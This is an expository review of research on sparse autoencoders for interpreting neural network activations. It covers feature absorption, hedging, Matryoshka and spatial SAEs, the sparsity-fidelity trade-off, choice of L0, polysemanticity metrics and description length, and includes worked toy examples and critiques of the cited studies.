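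For 657 of the latents, the closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine of at most 0.7. Adding one of these to the smaller SAE lowered the error in 628 cases, so most carried information that it lacked. One was active on "make sure", and its closest match, at a cosine of 0.35, was a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report". Adding all 657 cut the error by almost 10 per cent. The other 879 latents had closer matches, and adding one of them raised the error in 598 cases, because the smaller SAE already rebuilt that part of the activation and so added it twice. These latents could instead replace their counterparts, which usually lowered L0. The boundary at 0.7 is rough, since adding one of the other 281 lowered the error.

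Bussmann and Leask also built combined SAEs from the new latents found at each size. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But combined SAEs have many more active latents per token (a higher L0). One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. The better reconstruction therefore does not show that the combined dictionary is better.

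*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses stitching to test the stronger hope that a wide enough SAE yields canonical units, which it defines as unique, complete (none is missing) and atomic (none breaks down into smaller ones). Larger SAEs add useful latents that smaller ones lack, which shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents in large SAEs are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked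 the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what smaller ones learn.

The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. A meta-SAE is trained to produce sparse codes, like any other SAE, so the parts it finds may not be the model's own units. It also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and none of the very largest SAEs. Still, they have good reason to doubt that any single width is adequate. The same SAE can split common features too finely and still miss rare ones, as a commenter on the original stitching post pointed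 out.

### Absorption

Some splits cause little trouble. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants the general concept can use both. The researchers were more concerned about what they called absorption, in which a latent seems to track a general concept but stays inactive on some of its instances, where a more specific latent activates instead.

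Suppose "starts with E" is active on 10 per cent of tokens and "elephant" on 2 per cent, all within that 10 per cent. Their directions, e and p, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has the value 1 when active. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature, so its L0 is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A second dictionary replaces the elephant latent with one that points along e + p, and keeps the "starts with E" latent inactive on elephants. The "starts with E" latent is then active on 8 per cent of tokens and the new latent on 2 per cent, so the L0 is 0.10. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

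An ordinary encoder can produce this code. If the first latent has encoder weights e − p, its value is 0 on elephants and 1 on other words that start with E, even though its decoder direction is exactly right for "starts with E". The second latent needs only the weights p.

An L1 penalty also favours absorption. If dictionary directions must have length 1, the combined latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild an elephant, while the two true latents have values that sum to 2. Absorption therefore lowers the average sum per token from 0.12 to about 0.108. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can happen gradually. They give the first latent the encoder weights e − δp and the second the decoder direction p + δe, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact at every δ, and the values on an elephant token sum to 2 − δ. Their proof lets the second direction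 grow longer, but if lengths are fixed at 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ rises. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss.

Dorrell shows more generally that at a minimum of the L1 loss, no latent is active only when another latent is active. So no minimum contains both a general latent and a more specific one nested inside it, even if the network stores both features. Splitting is therefore not evidence that networks lack general concepts.

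The toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues bear this out. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the two independent features. When the general feature varied in strength, absorption was partial, and its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, at 0.22 in one example where the true value was 1. Some absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. SAEs trained with BatchTopK also absorbed features, because any latent they don't use on one token is available for another.

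The researchers looked for absorption in real SAEs using first letters, because the correct answer is known for every token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B. Then they looked for SAE latents that also detected first letters. In one SAE, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine. Its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

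The model used the S direction in the "short" latent. When a prompt asked for the word's first letter, removing the latent greatly lowered the model's score for S relative to other letters. Removing everything in the latent except the S direction had no significant effect. The model therefore probably does represent "short" as a word starting with S, even though the main latent was inactive.

Their absorption rate measures how often this happens among the tokens whose letter the probe gets right. A token counts if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and removing one other latent that points partly along the probe's direction has by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and became more common as SAEs became wider or sparser. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35 in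 a broad sweep of dictionaries.

The measure probably understates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. However, all these rates are for spelling, where absorption may be more common than for other concepts, because every word has a first letter and many words have their own latent.

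*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite error, in which one latent for fruit takes the place of separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that k fruits are present at once, that each differs from the shared direction by a component of length α, and that each active latent costs λ. One shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα², while separate latents cost kλ. The shared latent is cheaper when

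λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, the loss favours discarding the differences between fruits, so the general concept is kept and the specific ones are lost.

### Hedging

Using fewer latents might avoid absorption, because a narrower SAE has less room for combinations, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it causes latents to mix correlated features. When two such features have only one latent between them, a mixture of the two gives a lower squared error than either feature alone.

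Take two perpendicular features, each with length 1 and value 1 when active. Only the first is active with probability 0.2, only the second with probability 0.05, and both with probability 0.1. The best single direction is (0.894, 0.447), which contains half as much of the second feature as of the first:

| Active features | Probability | Error with (1, 0) | Error with (0.894, 0.447) |
|---|---|---|---|
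| First only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average over all tokens | | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The mixed latent has a larger error than the pure latent when only the first feature is active, but its advantage when both are active is greater. The pure latent still has the higher average error with a decoder offset. The best offset adds 0.15 of the second feature to every reconstruction and lowers that error only to about 0.13.

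A sparsity penalty helps in some cases. The mixed latent is active on 35 per cent of tokens and the pure one on 30 per cent, so a strong enough L1 penalty can favour the pure latent. In toy experiments, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher penalty removed hedging between positively correlated features. The penalty did not help when the second feature occurred only with the first, because the mixture is then active no more often than the pure latent. It also failed when the features tended to exclude each other, and the latent then included a negative amount of the second feature. With two latents, the SAE recovered both kinds of correlated pair, even at a low penalty, so the shortage of latents caused the mixing. An L0 that is too low can also cause latents to mix correlated features.

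To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the old one. The researchers compared the old latents with those in copies of the SAEs that had trained on the same text without the additions. They measured how much the old latents' directions had changed along those of the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

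This measure was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell sharply with width, but it was above zero at every width up to 65,536. In one case, an added latent came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. Absorption would not explain such changes, because it alters the general latent's encoder and leaves its decoder direction unchanged. Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because new latents learn directions along which activations vary a lot, and old latents may move along such directions for other reasons.

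Widening an SAE therefore makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Even very wide SAEs seem to have fewer latents than the model has features, so both problems can occur in the same SAE.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known remedy for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and train several overlapping dictionaries at once. The smallest contains the first m₁ latents, the next contains the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

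L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂₁ uses only the first m₁ latents, x̂₂ only the first m₂, and so on. The early latents must reconstruct activations without the later ones, so they tend to become general.

In the elephant example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with E" latent but not the "elephant" latent. If the "starts with E" latent is active on an elephant token, the smallest dictionary misses only the direction p, for an error of 1. If absorption makes that latent inactive, the smallest dictionary misses both directions, for an error of 2. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

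Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A much larger Matryoshka SAE kept the general latent intact alongside specific ones for names such as Lily and Sue.

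The gains came with modest drawbacks. Explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Those figures do not reflect hedging, which the smallest dictionary is prone to because it is a narrow SAE. With only one latent for "starts with E" and "elephant", the direction with the lowest error is about (0.97, 0.23) rather than (1, 0). The nested loss keeps the latent active on elephants but also tilts its direction towards the "elephant" feature.

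Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two errors. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so weighting the inner losses suitably might make them cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the three had different frequencies, no single weight removed both errors, and the best one left slight hedging towards the most common feature and slight absorption by the rarest. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each inner level at about 0.75 times the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But the right balance probably differs from feature to feature.

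*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Other remedies also do more than score each activation's sparsity separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains latents to form a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to inconsistent codes across different inputs, and adds a loss term that encourages consistency. Its experiments show less of both problems with no drop in reconstruction quality.

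### Using neighbouring image patches

Images offer a source of consistency because objects usually cover several neighbouring patches. A vision model such as DINOv2 computes an activation for each patch. An SAE trained on these activations often splits a region between latents. For example, a grass latent may be active on most of a lawn, while other latents cover the patches it misses. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this partly to the loss, which adds up a separate term for each patch. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the total unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour a code that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

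Minimising this loss means finding the most probable codes, assuming that the codes of different patches are independent. DINOv2's activations do not fit that assumption, because a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch a smooth code s for content it shares with its neighbours and a second code r for local detail. The encoder estimates s from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses r to represent what is left. The loss adds ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² for neighbouring patches i and j to the usual error and sparsity terms, which penalises abrupt changes in s. Another term penalises content in r that stays the same across neighbours.

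On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in an average of 288 of 300 settings across four SAE designs. But for three of the four designs, it reconstructed the data worse in every setting. The data contained the kind of spatial structure the method relies on, though Mencattini and colleagues did not generate them from their own statistical model, which would have made the test too easy.

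Mencattini and colleagues compared the best latent for each labelled type of object or surface in DINOv2 with a linear probe. For TopK SAEs, Spatial-SAE raised the latent's F1 score from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. The codes also followed the boundaries of labelled regions more closely, though the loss encourages this directly by rewarding similar codes in neighbouring patches. Spatial-SAE lost mainly fine detail. The standard SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts do not lie in these rapid changes. That is plausible for lawns and ceilings, but we cannot tell from agreement with human labels whether the vision model uses the detail that Spatial-SAE loses.

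## The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

SAE designs are usually compared by their sparsity–fidelity frontier, the best reconstruction of activations that a design achieves at each level of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs and Spatial-SAE both tend to do somewhat worse than ordinary SAEs by this standard. A design with a better frontier compresses activations better, but it may not be better at finding features.

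### How the frontier became the standard

To draw the frontier, researchers train a series of SAEs that differ only in λ or k, and plot each one's L0 against its fidelity. They measure fidelity by reconstruction error or by how much the language model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If one design has lower error than another at every L0, it offers the better trade-off however much a researcher values sparsity. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing the model's features, which made it attractive.

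The L1 penalty in early SAEs switches unneeded latents off, but it also shrinks the values of those that stay on. Suppose one latent, with value z, has to reconstruct an activation of length a that lies exactly along its direction. If the penalty has weight λ, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 3 and λ = 1 the latent takes the value 2.5 instead of 3. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects. One part of the Gated SAE's encoder decides which latents are active, another part estimates their values, and the penalty applies only to the first. On three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for similar fidelity. The ordinary SAEs had dictionaries 50 per cent wider, to compensate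 for needing less compute to train at the same width.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents traded off sparsity and fidelity better than ReLU SAEs and about as well as Gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with width. It was larger for the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction was spliced in than for reconstruction error.

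Both groups had goals beyond improving the frontier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also asked people to rate 342 latents as interpretable, uninterpretable or in between, mostly without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. So halving the number of active latents made the latents at most slightly easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues wrote that their aim was to find useful features, not to improve the frontier. They also thought it unfair to compare errors across widths, because a code can carry more information if it chooses its active latents from a longer list.

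### When the correct dictionary scores worse

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that the frontier can mislead at ordinary settings too. The researchers generated activations from 50 perpendicular feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features were randomly correlated, and their frequencies ranged from 5 per cent of inputs to about a third. On average, 11 features were active at once, a number the researchers call the true L0.

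BatchTopK SAEs trained on these data recovered every feature when L0 was set to 11. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

They then built the correct SAE by hand, with the true directions in both encoder and decoder, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. The correct SAE leaves out every active feature beyond its limit, whereas mixed latents rebuild parts of several features at once. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11. A training method that found a model's true features would therefore rank below methods that don't on a frontier plot in this range.

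A smaller experiment shows which features get mixed. Five features were each active on 40 per cent of inputs, and the first had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. The researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, although an average of 2 features were active per input. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso called this kind of mixing hedging when it occurred in SAEs with too few latents. Here the SAE had enough latents, but too few were active at once. Negative mixing could be widespread in SAEs trained on language models, because most topics rarely appear together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative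 component of Harry Potter.

They also prove that the correct dictionary does not minimise the error. Their simplest case has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and allows at most one active latent. Only the first feature is active on 40 per cent of inputs, and both are active on another 40 per cent. The correct dictionary misses the second feature whenever both are active, so its average error is 0.4. Pointing the first latent along (0.6, 0.4), rescaled to length 1, reduces the average error to 0.154. The error falls to zero if one latent represents the first feature and the other represents a mixture of both.

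The general theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, the same weights in encoder and decoder, and no offsets. Suppose latent i is active with value mᵢ, while feature j is present with value mⱼ but its latent missed the cut. Now tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. The error along the two directions changes from mⱼ² to

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

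Where feature j is present but its latent is inactive, the error falls at a rate of 2mᵢmⱼ for small ε. Where feature j is absent, or its own latent is active, the tilt adds error only in proportion to ε². For example, with mᵢ = 2, mⱼ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.63 in the first case, and rises from 0 to 0.04 where feature i is alone. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum and gradient descent moves away from it.

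The theorem applies whenever some inputs have more than k active features. If the average is 11, some inputs have more than 11, so an ordinary TopK SAE should move away from the correct dictionary even when k equals the true L0. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, which probably explains why it recovered the features when k was 11.

The theorem predicts a positive mixture whether or not the features are correlated, but in the experiments uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The decoder's offset may explain the difference, since the trained SAEs had one and the theorem leaves it out. An offset can supply the average amount of whatever the latents miss, and mixing then helps only to the extent that two features occur together more or less often than chance.

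Like a low L0, the choice of encoder can improve the frontier with wrong latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on large artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. Encoders that used matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

Some evidence also supports the frontier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for four designs on the same benchmark. With k set to 20, the designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by how closely their latents match the true features. But a BatchTopK SAE with k set to 100 explained 89 per cent of the variance even though the average cosine between a true feature and its best match was only 0.49.

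### Looking for the right L0

If L0 has a correct value, researchers need a way to find it without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

When many latents contain some of the same extra feature, they become more alike. If the true features are perpendicular and every latent contains a component of 0.3 along one shared direction, the cosine between any two latents rises from 0 to 0.09. In the model with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near 11 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, so the right L0 depends on the width of the dictionary.

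They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, at many values of L0. The similarity was high at low L0, fell steeply until L0 reached about 200, and then stayed nearly flat. As a separate check, they trained classifiers on a few latents at a time for more than 100 tasks taken from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). These also did best at an L0 of around 200. Results for Llama-3.2-1B were similar, with a clearer minimum. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated that the right L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

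This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence for the figure of 200. On layer 5 of Gemma, the similarity was lowest somewhere in the flat region, while the best classifiers were at the bend in the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one. Classifiers might also improve with L0 simply because a code with more active latents preserves more information. And the measure relies on the assumption that the true features are almost perpendicular, although a model might well store related concepts along similar directions.

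The measure also leaves out the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the right decoder direction but almost never be active, because TopK keeps only the largest activations and those belong to other latents.

Even a single layer may have no single right L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that latents need different thresholds, which BatchTopK cannot give them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, performed much better at high L0. In the artificial data, their L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties.

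Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. The SAE recovered the true features when the researchers started at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11.

### What monosemantic latents cost

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third quantity to the frontier's two. They call L0 the rate and reconstruction error the distortion, terms from the theory of data compression. For a dictionary of n latents, they define polysemanticity as

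P = average over latents of (1 − the largest cos²(dᵢ, wⱼ) over all true directions wⱼ)

A latent that points along a true direction, or exactly away from it, contributes 0. One that mixes two perpendicular features equally contributes 0.5, and the latent (0.894, 0.447) from the earlier example contributes 0.2. P measures only purity, so a dictionary whose latents all point along the same true feature would score a perfect 0.

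In their first theorem, they prove that requiring lower polysemanticity cannot reduce the lowest achievable L0 at a fixed error limit, or the lowest achievable error at a fixed L0. This needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter requirement only removes dictionaries from consideration, and the best of those left cannot beat the best of the original set. But the theorem proves little, because the same argument works for any other property in place of polysemanticity, and L0 and error may not rise at all.

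To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues make much stronger assumptions. The true directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each feature is either 0 or 1, the SAE has no offsets, and each reconstruction is a sum of whole features. For a monosemantic dictionary without duplicates, whose latents are active only when their features are present, they prove that

error + L0 = average number of active features

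Each active feature is either reconstructed, which adds 1 to L0, or missed, which adds 1 to the squared error. For example, take three features that are active on 50, 30 and 20 per cent of inputs, so that on average one feature is active. Suppose that the second occurs only when the first does:

| Latents | L0 | Error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First; second; third | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| First; second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
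| First; third | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| First without second; first and second together | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The dictionary in the last row is an exception to the law because one of its latents reconstructs two features but counts only once towards L0. To match its error, a monosemantic dictionary needs an L0 of 0.8 instead of 0.5. A better architecture or optimiser cannot remove this gap, because it results from how often the features occur together.

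The same assumptions determine when mixing features in one latent lowers the error. Suppose an SAE has two latents for three features, and one of the latents represents feature j. Replacing it with a latent for i and j together adds a feature to the reconstruction of every input that contains both, and removes one from the reconstruction of every input that contains j without i. The replacement therefore lowers the error if j occurs more often with i than without it.

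Mencattini and colleagues conclude that features mix because they often occur together, not because they correlate strongly. A feature that is almost always present occurs together with nearly every other feature, even if it is independent of them all. But this conclusion relies on the assumption that the SAE has no offsets. A decoder offset could represent a feature that is almost always present, leaving much less to gain from mixing it into other latents.

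The exact law fails once features vary in strength, overlap or come with noise, but the qualitative result seems less fragile. In an experiment with 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions must overlap, the researchers penalised polysemanticity to different degrees and found that purer dictionaries had a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's theorem drops the requirement that features be 0 or 1 but still assumes perpendicular directions.

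### Results on language models

Nobody can compute P for a language model, so researchers use tests on labelled concepts instead. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Besides the frontier, they measured absorption, automated interpretability, how well one latent can classify a labelled concept, and how well the SAE can be used to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from the model.

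Three further tests measure disentanglement, or whether different concepts have different latents. In one, called RAVEL, the researchers copy latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". With a good SAE, they can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. In another, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then remove the latents most closely tied to gender. If the classifier gets better at recognising professions, those latents represent gender separately from profession. In the last test, they remove the latents for one class and check whether detection of the other classes gets worse.

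Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, the ranking on the sparsity-fidelity frontier at an L0 below 100 was, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal (a ReLU SAE whose penalty changes during training) and ordinary ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs were fifth of seven, but at an L0 of 40 to 200 they were the best on absorption, classification and all three tests of disentanglement. Their advantage grew with dictionary size because most other designs became worse at isolating concepts.

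Matryoshka training directly discourages absorption, so the absorption result is expected, but nothing in the loss targets gender, professions or the language spoken in Paris. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on the smaller Pythia-160M they did no better at separating gender from profession. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work. The tests also cover only a few concepts that people had already labelled, a small part of any dictionary.

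The frontier was still somewhat informative, because ReLU SAEs came last on it and also did worst on absorption and disentanglement. Karvonen and colleagues call a good frontier "necessary but not sufficient". If *Sparse but Wrong* is right, a good frontier is not strictly necessary either, since below the true L0 a correct dictionary must reconstruct worse than some incorrect dictionary with the same L0.

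SAEBench also found no L0 that was best for every purpose. People and language models often find sparser latents easier to describe, but two of the disentanglement tests favoured an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, lower than the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose for the same model.

### Do the metrics track polysemanticity?

Mencattini and colleagues used their first theorem to test nine of SAEBench's metrics. They compared pairs of SAEs in which the first had no higher L0 and no higher error than the second. They reasoned that the first SAE should be at least as polysemantic as the second, and counted how often each metric ranked the first as less polysemantic. A perfect metric would never do so, and a random one would do so half the time.

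On TopK SAEs for Gemma, automated interpretability failed on 89 per cent of pairs, absorption on 48 per cent and classification from a few latents on 35 per cent. On ReLU SAEs, the figures were 99, 77 and 71 per cent. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive metric, tracks it worst.

The audit does not justify such a strong verdict. The theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits, but the audit compares SAEs that researchers happened to train. One trained SAE can be less sparse, have higher reconstruction error and be more polysemantic than another. In the toy model from *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features and the one with an L0 of 18 did not. If the SAE with the lower L0 also had lower error, a metric that correctly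 scored it as purer would fail the audit on that pair.

Width is another problem. Among SAEs of one design and width, a lower L0 normally means a higher error, so most pairs in which one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error probably differ in width. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rise with width. The metric could therefore fail on most pairs just because the narrower latents of a wide SAE are easier to describe. That may be because they are purer or because they are more specific, and we cannot tell which from the audit. A more direct check is to score an SAE that is known to be correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this on artificial data, comparing a perfect SAE with deliberately damaged ones.

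### Choosing by description length

The frontier leaves researchers to decide which point on it to use. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message must say which latent it is and what value it has. With n latents and B bits per value, the length is at most about

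L0 × (B + log₂ n)

A wider dictionary can lower L0, but identifying each active latent then takes more bits. An SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens is the other extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for it, but they multiplied B by log₂ n. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin. A dictionary that memorised only the activations in a dataset would do better, because a label that picks out one of a billion activations takes just 30 bits. Excluding such a dictionary requires either counting the bits needed to send the dictionary too or measuring the error on new text.

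Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a maximum error, train SAEs of different widths that meet that limit, and choose the one with the shortest description. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Wide, very sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This result is appealing, but the researchers judged it by eye, and nobody knows whether strokes are the right units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses the same criterion to compare groups of latents with single ones.

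Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that researchers cannot use the method to choose an L0 for a given width, because changing L0 at a fixed width also changes the error. Researchers must also choose the maximum error, so the method is still partly arbitrary.

A more serious question is whether a short description favours the true features any more than a low L0 does. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. To compute its description length, they add up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on. If each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, the results are:

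| Both active | Correlation | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Unlike minimizing L0, minimizing description length selects the right dictionary when the features are independent, but a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to make it select the wrong one. In the earlier example with three features, it also selects the mixed dictionary, which needs 1.60 bits, over the monosemantic one, which has the same error but needs 1.88. Mencattini and colleagues' first theorem also applies to description length, because its proof still works if bits replace L0.

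Absorption is a harder test. In the earlier example, "starts with E" was active on 10 per cent of tokens and "elephant" on 2 per cent. The true dictionary takes 0.610 bits per token and the absorbed one 0.544, so description length favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code for such cases, which encodes the specific feature only when the general one is present. This reduces the true dictionary's description length to 0.541 bits. But a hierarchical code also works for the absorbed dictionary. It first records whether the token is "elephant" and, only if it isn't, whether it is another word that starts with E. That also takes 0.541 bits, because both dictionaries distinguish the same three cases. With the most efficient code, compression therefore gives no reason to prefer either dictionary, and a preference for the true hierarchy needs some other basis.

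## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

In splicing, a researcher replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction, runs the rest of the language model, and compares its predictions with the original ones. Squared error and description length don't require running the model on the reconstruction. Splicing is closer to a test of used variables, the quantities that the model's later computation depends on, because it counts only the reconstruction errors that change the model's predictions.

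### How to score a splice

The model processes a text up to a chosen layer. The SAE then replaces each token's activation x with its reconstruction x̂, and the remaining layers run as usual. Most of the experiments below make this replacement in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Later layers receive the output of earlier layers only through this vector, so the reconstruction has to preserve everything in it that the model still needs.

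The most common score is the rise in cross-entropy caused by splicing in the reconstruction. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If splicing lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, −ln p for that token rises by ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

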